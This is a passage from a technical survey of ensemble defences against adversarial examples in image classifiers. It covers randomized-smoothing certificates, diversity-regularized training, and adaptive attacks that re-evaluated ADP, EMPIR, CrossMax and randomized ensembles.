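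In both examples, smoothing leaves the boundary where it was and only corrects the score. Cohen and colleagues prove that this holds for every two-class linear classifier. But smoothing removes boundaries that are close together compared with σ. The earlier rule that switched between margins 1.5(x − 0.4) and 1.5(x − 0.7) at x = 0.5 had boundaries at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and smoothing with σ = 0.2 leaves only one, at about 0.63. At x = 0.45 the original ensemble returns A, but 70% of the noisy copies get label B, so the smoothed ensemble returns B with a certified radius of 0.10.

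The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. Anyone who computes certificates with noise but deploys the ensemble without it is certifying one function and running another, which is the same mistake made with cascades.

### Smoothing before or after combining

Yang and colleagues call their method ensemble-before-smoothing. They run every component on each noisy copy and apply the combination rule to get one label per copy. They then count these labels and apply the theorem to the whole ensemble. The method works for any combination rule, including a router's choice of experts, because all the switching happens inside the base classifier.

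Smoothing each component first and then selecting among them can bring the jumps back. P and Q are constant, so noise doesn't change their outputs, and a rule that switches between the smoothed versions at x = 0.5 still jumps from −0.4 to +0.4. The max-margin rule has the same problem with the components whose margins are 0.6 + 0.1x and −0.6 + 0.1x. Averaging a linear margin over symmetric noise leaves it unchanged, so the ensemble's score still jumps from −0.6 to 0.6 at x = 0.

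The order of smoothing and combining matters much less for averaging and voting. An average of smoothed scores is the same as a smoothed average of scores, and it can't jump in either case. The guarantees based on counting deciding votes still apply when the votes are the labels of smoothed components. Only rules that choose a component need a separate certificate for the choice, such as the one Sun and colleagues compute for their noise levels.

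Yang and colleagues also analyse components smoothed beforehand, because their Theorem 1 requires β-smoothness. They prove that averaging any component's class probabilities over Gaussian noise makes them β-smooth with β = 2/σ². This β is too large to certify much. Since probability margins never exceed 1, Theorem 1 then gives a radius of at most σ/√2, or about 0.71σ, even if the components' gradients cancel completely, whereas counting labels can certify up to 3.8σ. Theorem 1 also requires the gradient of the smoothed scores, and the number of samples needed to estimate it grows in proportion to the number of input coordinates.

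They therefore use Theorem 1 to decide how to train the components and ensemble-before-smoothing to certify the result. The link between the two is approximate because Theorem 1 concerns average scores, while the certificate depends on how often the ensemble predicts each label. If a two-class ensemble gives A a score of 0.51 on every noisy copy, A's average score is 0.51, but the ensemble labels every copy A. The approximation affects how well the theorem predicts the certificate's size, but not whether the certificate is valid.

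An appendix to the paper compares the smoothing strategies theoretically. In the experiments, Yang and colleagues tested only ensemble-before-smoothing because they expected the other order to perform similarly. That expectation is plausible for averages, but for selection rules, the experiments don't show how much worse the wrong order performs in practice.

### Why an ensemble is a good base classifier

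The guarantee holds for any base classifier, but the radius is large only if the classifier labels noisy copies of an input consistently. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) argue in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* that averaging several networks improves this consistency.

Suppose there are two classes and a network's margin on noisy copies of an input is roughly normal, with mean μ and standard deviation s. The margin is positive with probability about Φ(μ/s), so the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) is about σμ/s. Halving s with μ and σ fixed would double the radius.

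Now average k networks that all have this mean and standard deviation, and let ζ be the correlation between any two networks' margins across the noisy copies. The mean stays at μ, and the variance is multiplied by

(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k

With ζ = 0, the variance falls in proportion to the number of networks. With ζ = 1, the networks all respond to noise in the same way and averaging doesn't help. Otherwise the factor approaches ζ as k grows, so a few networks provide most of the benefit. For ζ = 0.5, μ = s and σ = 0.5, the results are:

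| Networks | Variance compared with one network | pA | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 89% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 91% | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 92% | 0.70 |

For linear components, this is the cancellation of gradients in another form. Noise changes a linear margin by the dot product of the gradient and the noise. If two margins have gradients of equal length at an angle θ, their correlation is therefore cos θ. Averaging them multiplies the standard deviation by cos(θ/2) and so increases the radius by a factor of 1/cos(θ/2), the same factor found earlier for averages without noise.

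Lower variance helps only where the mean margin favours the correct class. If the mean favours a wrong class, averaging makes the ensemble return the wrong label more consistently. Horváth and colleagues also model variation from training, since networks that start from different random weights have different mean margins for the same input. After training, these means are fixed, and the margins vary only because of the noise added to each copy of the input.

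In the experiments, the components had the same architecture and differed only in the random seed used for training. The table gives the average certified radius, where images without a correct certified label count as zero. The components were trained on noisy images alone, on noisy images with a penalty for inconsistent outputs, or on noisy images that an attacker had also altered.

| Data set and training | Networks in ensemble | One network | Ensemble | Gain |
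|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noisy images | 10 | 0.535 | 0.648 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency penalty | 10 | 0.708 | 0.756 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, attacked images | 10 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 3% |
| ImageNet, noisy images | 3 | 0.875 | 0.968 | 11% |
| ImageNet, consistency penalty | 3 | 1.022 | 1.108 | 8% |
| ImageNet, attacked images | 3 | 1.011 | 1.065 | 5% |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 5% to 21% over the strongest component, but the gain in the third row is below that range. The gains are largest for the simplest training method, probably because the other methods already reduce the variation under noise. Each figure comes from 500 test images, so differences of a few per cent are less certain than they look.

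Size alone doesn't explain the gain, since on CIFAR-10 three small networks trained on noisy images beat one large network with more than twice as many parameters as the three combined. Sampling more noisy copies can't replace adding networks, because it makes the estimate of pA more precise without increasing pA. For one image, the model of Horváth and colleagues predicts that going from one network to 50 raises the expected certified radius by 191%, while using 50 times as many copies with one network raises it by only 28%.

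### Reducing the number of samples

Smoothing already takes a lot of computation, and an ensemble of ten takes ten times as much, so Horváth and colleagues propose two ways to reduce it. The first is for users who only want to know whether an input is robust at a given radius, which often takes far fewer copies. The method tests 100 copies, then if necessary 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 fresh ones, and stops as soon as it can either certify the radius or conclude that certification will probably fail. Each of the four stages is allowed a 0.025% chance of issuing a false certificate, which keeps the total chance to at most 0.1%. If all 100 copies in the first stage get the same label, pA is at least 0.92 at this confidence, which is enough to certify a radius of 1.4σ.

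Ten networks on CIFAR-10 needed 55 times fewer samples at radius 0.25 with σ = 0.25, and 6.4 times fewer at radius 1.5 with σ = 0.5. The reduction was smaller at radius 1.5 because large radii require a pA close to 1 and hence many copies. Most of the saving comes from stopping early rather than from using an ensemble, since a single network also needed up to 34 times fewer samples.

The other way to reduce computation is to skip some of the networks. For each noisy copy, the ensemble runs its most accurate networks first. If the first K agree on the label, it skips the rest and averages only those K networks' scores. With K = 2, an ensemble of ten ran about three times as fast and kept 81% of its gain in average certified radius. With K = 5, it kept the whole gain and ran 1.6 times as fast.

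This shortcut introduces a switching surface, where a tiny change to a noisy copy can decide whether the remaining networks run. Such a switch could make the certificates false in a cascade with component certificates, but here they remain valid because the smoothing is applied to the whole base classifier, including the shortcut.

### Diversity-regularized training

Networks that differ only in their random seed still respond to noise in similar ways. Yang and colleagues therefore train the components together and add two penalties to the usual training loss. They apply the penalties to every pair of components that both label a noisy training image correctly. They compute the penalties from each component's margin between the correct class and its own runner-up class.

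- The gradient diversity loss is the length of the sum of the two margins' gradients.
- The confidence margin loss is minus the sum of the two margins, so minimising it makes the margins larger.

Training can reduce the gradient diversity loss by diversifying the components' gradients or by making the components flatter. In separate tests, both penalties raised certified accuracy, and the gradient diversity loss helped most at large radii.

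The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. All ensembles have three components, and all components trained on noisy images that an attacker had also altered:

| Classifier | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 68.9% | 54.4% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 15.7% |
| Average | 71.8% | 57.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% | 16.0% |
| Max-margin | 71.4% | 57.6% | 36.2% | 23.9% | 16.2% |
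| Average, with diversity training | 72.6% | 60.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% | 20.3% |
| Max-margin, with diversity training | 72.6% | 60.2% | 39.4% | 30.4% | 20.1% |

At radius 1.5, averaging three networks adds 2.3 percentage points to certified accuracy, and diversity training adds another 6.1. The max-margin rule does about as well as averaging throughout, so its jumps had no visible effect on certified accuracy when smoothing was applied after the combination.

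Each column shows the result for the noise level that works best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves all the results in a row. For example, with σ = 0.5, 100,000 copies aren't enough to certify a radius of 2.0, and a larger σ would lower the accuracy at radius 0.

On ImageNet, diversity training had a clear cost. For averages of three networks, the results were:

| Training | Radius 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
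|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without diversity losses | 55.2% | 44.4% | 28.2% | 22.0% |
| With diversity losses | 49.8% | 44.4% | 30.4% | 23.2% |

On ImageNet, diversity training lowered the ensemble's accuracy on unaltered images by 5.4 percentage points and raised its certified accuracy at large radii by at most about three. It is therefore worthwhile on this dataset only if certified accuracy at these radii matters more than accuracy on unaltered images.

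### Later designs and current accuracy

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) adds noise to the network's weights as well as to its input. Each random draw of the weights gives a slightly different network, so the ensemble has infinitely many components. The classifier returns the most frequent label over all draws of weights and input noise. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues allows a random base classifier, so its certificate applies here too.

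Jin and colleagues prove a different kind of guarantee, about the whole distribution of inputs. It bounds the error rate on new data, even if an attacker perturbs each input within a certified radius. The bound is the share of training examples that the classifier fails to label correctly by a chosen margin, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. It applies to two-class problems and holds with high probability over the choice of training data. The bound doesn't identify which new inputs the classifier will get wrong.

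Both the error bound and the radius depend on the spectral norm of each layer's weights, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. This norm depends on the lengths of the layer's weight vectors and the angles between them. Ordinary training methods already limit the lengths, so Jin and colleagues penalise small angles. To limit the computation, they feed Gaussian noise into the layer and penalise correlations between its outputs. They report that the penalty improved certified robustness on a range of data sets with little extra training time.

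*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) instead combines five networks that differ by design. Each learns from a teacher network's class probabilities, softened to a different degree. The amount of training noise also varies, by up to half its base value in either direction. One of the two combination rules averages the networks' probabilities, weighting each network in proportion to its certified accuracy on separate validation images. The other takes the geometric median, the list of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the networks' own lists, which limits the influence of a single outlier. Both rules combine the networks before smoothing, so the theorem's proof covers them unchanged.

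The table compares certified accuracy with that of a single smoothed network and SWEEN, an earlier weighted ensemble. The median column uses the same noise level for all networks, and the weighted column uses varied noise:

| Data set, σ and radius | One network | SWEEN | CEAR, median | CEAR, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, σ = 0.5, radius 1.5 | 39% | 50% | 55% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25, radius 0.5 | 37% | 46% | 51% | 49% |
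| CIFAR-10, σ = 1, radius 1.0 | 11% | 16% | 16% | 20% |
| TinyImageNet, σ = 0.125, radius 0.3 | 13% | 18% | 25% | 26% |

The gains over SWEEN range from zero to eight percentage points. Some of the published figures need checking. For a single network on TinyImageNet with σ = 0.25, the paper gives 7% certified accuracy at radius 0.4 and 9% at radius 0.5. These figures can't both be right, because every image certified at 0.5 is also certified at 0.4.

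Sadig and colleagues don't compare CEAR with diversity-regularized training, which did better on CIFAR-10 four years earlier with networks of the same design. At radius 1.5, CEAR's best result at any noise level is 15%, compared with 30.3% for Yang and colleagues' diversity-regularized ensemble. At radius 0.5, the figures are 51% and 60.2%. The single networks in the CEAR experiments were also weaker, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

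Smoothed ensembles also compete with single networks that need no noise. The 2026 Lipschitz-limited network of Hu and colleagues certifies 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.14. The ensembles of Yang and colleagues can't match this, since their best accuracy even at radius 0 is 81.5%. But the network certifies 55.8% at radius 0.42, while the 2022 ensemble certifies 60.2% at the larger radius of 0.5. Even where its certified accuracy is lower, the network has a practical advantage because it gives its certificates in a single run without sampling error.

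### Costs and limits

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image, using 100,000 noisy copies of each on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Predicting a label without certifying a radius is much faster. With 100 copies, prediction took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because no label was far enough ahead. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. An ensemble multiplies these times by the number of components unless it can skip some of them.

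An attacker can make the classifier abstain even within the certified radius. The theorem guarantees that the correct label remains the most likely one, but a perturbation can make its lead too small for sampling to detect. The classifier then abstains instead of returning a wrong label. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the label keeps a minimum lead.

More noise allows larger certificates but hides more of the image. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, accuracy on unaltered images was 67% with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. The weighted CEAR ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell similarly, from 76% to 68% to 47%. The base classifier must also be trained on noisy images, because training only on clean ones doesn't teach it to label noisy copies correctly.

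The guarantee is for Euclidean distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker who may change each by up to 8/255 can make a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74. A certificate at radius 1.75 covers all such changes, and the best ensemble of Yang and colleagues has such a certificate for 24.1% of test images. A standard ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so the length can reach 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, certifying that radius would take noise with a standard deviation of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of a pixel value.

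Other kinds of noise give certificates for other distance measures, but they don't solve this problem. Horváth and colleagues cite two papers showing that when a perturbation is measured by its largest change to any coordinate, the radius that smoothing can certify shrinks quickly as the number of coordinates grows.

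## Testing ensembles with attacks

Many ensembles have no useful certificate, so researchers estimate their robustness by measuring how often they stay correct under attack. This estimate can be far too high because the usual attacks follow the gradient of the score, and combining components can leave a gradient that is zero or points away from the nearest boundary.

### Gradients that mislead the search

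Suppose three components vote, with margins 1.5(x − 0.4), 1.5(x − 0.7) and a constant 0.75. At x = 0.41, the first and third vote for A and the second for B, so A wins 2–1. Just below x = 0.4, the first component switches to B and B wins, so the boundary is only 0.01 away. But the vote count is constant between 0.4 and 0.7, so its slope at 0.41 is zero and PGD doesn't move. If we took the failed attack as evidence of robustness, we would wrongly conclude that the label is stable at every radius.

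Starting the attack from a random point helps in this example, where the input can only move left or right. It helps much less for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, because a random step of length r typically changes the distance to a given flat boundary by only about r/55. The step would have to be about 0.55 long to cover a distance of 0.01.

With a selection rule, the gradient can point away from the nearest decision boundary. The earlier rule used the margin 1.5(x − 0.4) for x < 0.5 and 1.5(x − 0.7) for x ≥ 0.5. At x = 0.49 it returns A, and an attacker who uses the gradient to reduce the margin moves left, towards the boundary at 0.4. But the nearest boundary is the switch at 0.5, which is 0.01 to the right. If the attacker can move the input by at most 0.05, following the gradient leads to 0.44, where the rule still returns A, so the attack fails. Researchers use the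 term gradient masking for cases where the local gradient doesn't help find the nearest adversarial example.

### Attacks designed for the ensemble

An adaptive attack is a search designed for the defence under test. The simplest adaptive attack on a vote follows the gradient of a smooth stand-in, such as the average margin, and checks the real vote after each step. In the voting example the average margin is x − 0.3, so the attacker lowers x, and the vote flips after a step of just over 0.01. The average margin still favours A by about 0.1, but the attack uses it only to choose a direction.

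Following the average sometimes takes the attacker in a poor direction. For instance, the average may fall fastest when one component is fooled by a wide margin, but the attacker needs two votes. The attacker can then target the components jointly, either by trying each pair or by always stepping against the component that is closest to changing its label among those still correct. If the defence has random parts, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

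Most developers of defences already know these methods. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Nearly all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, yet stronger ones greatly reduced the accuracy of every defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. This limits what AutoAttack can show, since it runs the same four attacks against every classifier. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still describes it as the de facto standard for measuring robustness.

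*Adversarial Frontiers* also warns that testing at a single perturbation limit can make a failed attack look like robustness. Testing at several limits is a simple way to check for this. If an attacker may change each pixel by half its range, they can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Any higher accuracy at that limit means the attack is failing.

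### Diversity defences and their re-evaluations

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training, which encourages the components of an average to agree on the correct class but differ in how they rank the wrong ones. For each training image, the method removes the correct class from every component's list of probabilities and rescales what remains to length 1. It measures diversity as the squared volume that these vectors span, which is 1 if they are mutually perpendicular and 0 if two of them coincide. Training rewards the logarithm of this diversity and the uncertainty of the averaged prediction.

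With three components and ten classes, each component ideally spreads the probability it doesn't give to the correct class over a different set of three wrong classes. If the correct class gets 0.7, each of those three gets 0.1. An adversarial example that pushes one component towards one of its three wrong classes should then be less likely to fool the others.

On CIFAR-10, under a PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.01, accuracy was 48.4% for an ensemble trained with ADP and 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble. The attack took only ten steps, each a tenth of the limit, so a pixel that started at one end of its permitted range couldn't reach the other.

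Tramèr and colleagues attacked the released model. Tripling the step size alone cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and taking 250 steps cut it to 10%. Starting three times from random points reduced it to 7%. They then used a different kind of attack, which starts from a distant misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Repeating this attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

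This ensemble averages probabilities, so it has neither a flat vote count nor a jump. The overestimate came mostly from stopping the search too early. The result also fits Theorem 1, since disagreement about the wrong classes can widen the average's margin over each of them, but ADP training doesn't directly limit the length of the summed gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues noted as a warning sign that, at a limit of 0.02, the ADP ensemble seemed more robust than an adversarially trained one (30.4% against 27.8%), but those figures come from different attacks. Under PGD, the adversarially trained ensemble was ahead in the original paper, with 32.8%. Pang and colleagues also combined the two methods and reported 36.2%, again with ten steps. The re-evaluation covered only ADP training by itself.

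Tramèr and colleagues tested two other ensembles. The first, by Verma and Swami, gives each class a binary code and trains each network to predict one digit of it. The ensemble returns the class whose code is nearest to the predictions. Verma and Swami reported nearly 40% accuracy even when the attacker could change each pixel by half its range, but such accuracy is impossible with ten equally common classes. The reported figure was too high because a chain of exponentials and logarithms made the gradient numerically unstable. Attacking the networks' raw scores avoided this problem.

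The second ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote of three networks that store their numbers at different precisions. Tramèr and colleagues used the average of the three networks' probabilities as a smooth stand-in for the vote. Running 100 steps of PGD on this average was enough to reduce EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5%.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A more recent defence combines predictions from inside a single network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, feed the network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and attach a simple classifier to several of its layers. They observed that an attack on the final output often leaves the predictions of earlier layers intact. To keep one fooled layer from dominating, they replace the average with a rule called CrossMax:

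1. From each component's scores, subtract that component's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any component now gives the class.
3. Give each class the median of its remaining scores, or the k-th highest when the components are layers of one network.

Suppose three components score classes A and B at (2, 1), (3, 1) and (0, 9). Averaging returns B because of the third component's score of 9. After the first step of CrossMax, the scores are (0, −1), (0, −2) and (−9, 0), and the second step changes nothing. The medians are 0 for A and −1 for B, so CrossMax returns A with a margin of 1.

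This is also the median of the three signed margins 1, 2 and −9. With two classes, an odd number of components and at least one component voting for each class, the median version of CrossMax always gives the median signed margin. It is then a majority vote with the continuous score described earlier. But except at ties, the gradient of the median is the gradient of one component, and it changes abruptly when another component becomes the median. A continuous score can therefore still mislead an attack that follows its gradient.

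Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, which could change each pixel by up to 8/255. They did not use adversarial training. They also found that attacks on the model produced images a person could interpret, a property many researchers associate with robust models.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and strengthened their attack one step at a time:

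| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD against a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The adversarial images in the last three rows were each made against the modified model and then tested on the real defence. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with the smooth stand-in. Keeping the best result from two attacks for each image gave 10.9% and 13.6%.

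The test used 100 images per data set, so each figure is uncertain by several percentage points, which is far less than the drop. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the larger models behind the 72% figure or the adversarially trained versions, because neither was public. Fort discovered an error in their first report that allowed perturbations ten times too large. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the finished images and checking them with a separate program.

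The table sets the claims beside the later measurements. All of them limit the change to each pixel:

| Defence | Data set | Claimed accuracy under attack | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP training | CIFAR-10 | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
| Binary codes | CIFAR-10 | 57% at 0.031 | under 5% at 0.031 |
| EMPIR | CIFAR-10 | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-10 | about 72% at 8/255 (62% when retrained) | 11% at 8/255 |
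| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-100 | about 48% at 8/255 | 14% at 8/255 |

The new result refutes the claim about EMPIR even though the perturbation limits differ. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.1 can use every perturbation that stays within 0.031, so accuracy at 0.1 is at most 1.5%.

*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) uses adaptive attacks to test ensembles that classify several transformed versions of an input, and concludes that these ensembles can't provide the expected robustness either.

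### Voting among components that are already robust

The components in these defences had little robustness of their own. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) instead combines three adversarially trained networks by majority vote. The training methods included plain training on PGD examples, as well as TRADES and MART, which balance accuracy on unaltered images against robustness in different ways.

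Their main attack repeatedly steps against the weakest component that still predicts the correct class. They compared it with the usual attack on the sum of the scores, using a modified AutoAttack in both cases. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel:

| Voters | Attack on summed scores | Attack on the weakest voter |
|---|---|---|
| Three TRADES networks | 58.9% | 54.9% |
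| Two TRADES, one PGD | 65.0% | 56.0% |
| One each of PGD, MART and TRADES | 65.2% | 57.3% |

The attack on summed scores missed more successful perturbations when the voters were more varied, so using it alone would have exaggerated the benefit of diversity. Under the better attack, the mixed vote's 57.3% still exceeds the 54.9% of MART, its best member. A vote of three TRADES networks gained less than one percentage point over a single TRADES network's 54.1%. When Devvrit and colleagues chose three voters from a pool of seven training methods, the best combination reached 59.8%, compared with 57.6% for the best network in the pool.

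Gains of two or three points are plausible but uncertain. A vote is harder to attack than a single network, so its measured accuracy under attack may be further above the true value. Devvrit and colleagues also report accuracy under the single attack that worked best overall. If different attacks succeed on different images, the figure would be lower if an image counted as correct only when the ensemble classified it correctly under every attack.

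Voting isn't always better than summing the scores. For the mixture of PGD, MART and TRADES, summing gave only 51.9%, because the weaker PGD network could shift the total towards a wrong class. But for three TRADES networks, summing gave 56.4% and voting 54.9%. *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024) tested ensembles with adversarial examples made for other models and also found averaging better than voting, by about one percentage point.

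### Drawing one component at random

A randomized ensemble draws one component for each query, using the same probabilities for every input. The attacker knows the components and the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. Only one component runs per query, so a query takes no more computation than it would with a single network of the same size.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, use game theory to argue for randomized ensembles. Their model has no equilibrium when the classifier and the attacker both use fixed strategies, because at least one side can always improve by changing its strategy. They prove that for any deterministic classifier, there is a randomized one that outperforms it. The proof assumes that the attacker's objective includes a penalty term. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a randomized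 ensemble had 55% accuracy under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

This attack maximises the average loss over the components. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the perturbation with the highest average loss may fool none of them.

An attack that maximizes the average loss can make an ensemble look more robust than it is. Suppose the ensemble draws each of the two components with margins 0.5 + u and 0.5 + v half the time, where u and v are perpendicular, and the attacker can move the input by up to 0.6. The average loss is highest at u = v = −0.42, where both margins are still 0.08, so the attack fails and the ensemble looks fully robust on this input. But moving to u = −0.6 and v = 0 fools the first component, so the true accuracy is 50%. Averaging the two margins would be safer here than drawing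 at random, because the average's boundary is 0.71 away, beyond the attacker's reach.

Searching more thoroughly for the maximum average loss doesn't help an attack if the ensemble correctly classifies the input at that maximum. In one experiment, adding a random start and ten restarts to the average-loss attack raised the ensemble's measured accuracy from 61.1% to 63.0%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the components one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each, it estimates the nearest boundary from the gradient and tilts the current perturbation just enough to cross it. It keeps the change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise. For two-class linear components that all classify the input correctly, ARC is guaranteed to find a perturbation that fools at least one of them if such a perturbation exists. For neural networks, it repeats the procedure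 in small steps, without that guarantee.

They trained pairs of networks with the method of Pinot and colleagues. The first network is adversarially trained, and the second learns from adversarial examples made for the first. The limit per pixel was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other data sets, which include SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers:

| Data set | First network alone, PGD | Random pair, average-loss attack | Random pair, ARC |
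|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The entire apparent gain disappears in every row. The ensembles drew the first network about 90% of the time. If the second network were almost always wrong under attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be about 90% of 45.7%, or 41.1%, which is close to the measured 40.7%. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities of drawing each network and attacked with ARC, always using the first network gave the best result.

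They also drew at random from three networks trained with DVERGE, a method meant to give each network different weaknesses. Each network kept about 87% accuracy on adversarial examples made for the others. If no perturbation could fool more than one of them, the randomized ensemble would keep about two thirds of its accuracy under attack. Its accuracy was 14.9% under ARC and 43.4% under the average-loss attack. Low transfer between the networks thus gave little protection against a perturbation aimed at several of them.

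### When random drawing can help

These failures don't rule out randomized ensembles in principle. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give an exact condition for a gain. Adversarial risk is the expected error rate when an attacker chooses the worst permitted change to each input. They prove that

risk of the randomized ensemble = average risk of its components − average gap

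where the first average uses the probabilities of the draw. The gap at an input is the total probability of the components that the attacker can fool separately, minus the largest total probability that a single perturbation can fool. In the perpendicular example the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the components' boundaries are parallel and face the same way, one perturbation fools all the vulnerable components and the gap is zero.

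The gap is never negative, so a randomized ensemble is at least as robust as its components are on average. It beats its best component only if the average gap exceeds the difference between the components' average risk and the lowest risk. Suppose two equally likely components have risks of 40% and 60%. Their average risk is 50%, so the average gap must be more than ten percentage points. The gap is one half on inputs where the attacker can fool either component but not both at once, and zero on all others, so more than 20% of inputs must be of the first kind. At most 40% can be, because the better component can be fooled on only 40% of inputs. The average gap is therefore at most 20 points, and the ensemble's risk is at least 30%.

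For pairs, this result is equivalent to one in a later paper by Dbouk and Shanbhag, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023). They also point out that random drawing can never be worse than the worst component, whereas averaging can. Suppose one component has margins of 0.1 and −0.5 for the correct class on two images, and another has −0.5 and 0.1. Each component gets one image right, and a random draw is expected to get one right too. The averaged margin is −0.2 on both images, so averaging gets both wrong.

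### A deterministic ensemble that does at least as well

For two classes, A and B, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for every randomized ensemble, some deterministic weighted vote has equal or lower adversarial risk. Let h(x) be the total probability of the components that return A at x. The vote returns A if h(x) exceeds a threshold t, and B otherwise.

Suppose an input's correct label is A, and let q be the lowest value of h that the attacker can reach. The randomized ensemble is wrong with probability 1 − q. The deterministic classifier is wrong exactly when t is at least q, which is true for a fraction 1 − q of the thresholds between 0 and 1. The same argument works for inputs labelled B. The randomized ensemble's risk is therefore the average of the deterministic classifier's risks over all thresholds, so at least one threshold t gives a risk no higher than the randomized ensemble's.

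For an ensemble with n equally likely components, only n of these classifiers are distinct. With three components, the first returns A if at least one component does, the second if at least two do, and the third if all three do. The second is the majority vote, but the theorem doesn't establish which of the three is best. A low threshold protects inputs labelled A but makes those labelled B more vulnerable, so the choice depends on the data.

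This doesn't contradict the result that drawing a component at random can beat every component on its own, because a weighted vote may be a more complex classifier than any of them. The theorem guarantees that a good threshold exists but gives no method for training the components. The theorem also fails with more than two classes. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues cite an example with more than two classes where the best classifier has to be random.

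*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) removes the randomness in another way, by fixing a number of random draws in advance and taking a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. With enough draws, the vote's adversarial loss is, with high probability, closely related to that of the randomized classifier. The number of draws needed grows only logarithmically with the number of perturbations available to the attacker.

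A fixed vote also removes a randomized ensemble's weakness to repeated attempts. Adversarial risk doesn't capture this weakness because it averages over single queries, but Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that other researchers consider an attacker who can try repeatedly and needs only one success. If a perturbed image fools a randomized ensemble half the time, submitting it five times will fool the ensemble at least once with probability 97%.

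### Recent tests and the gains that remain

Recent work still reports large gains based on weaker tests. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) studies systems that detect intrusions in computer networks. Among the defences tested, a combination of adversarially trained ensembles of decision trees was the most robust, but only against adversarial examples made for other models. Decision trees have the same problem as a hard vote, because their scores are flat almost everywhere. Using examples made for a smooth model is a sensible first attack, but an attacker who knows the ensemble could search for inputs that change its trees' outputs.

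Voting among adversarially trained networks gained two or three points, the only empirical gain measured here that has held up under attacks designed for the ensemble. The defence's own developers designed those attacks.
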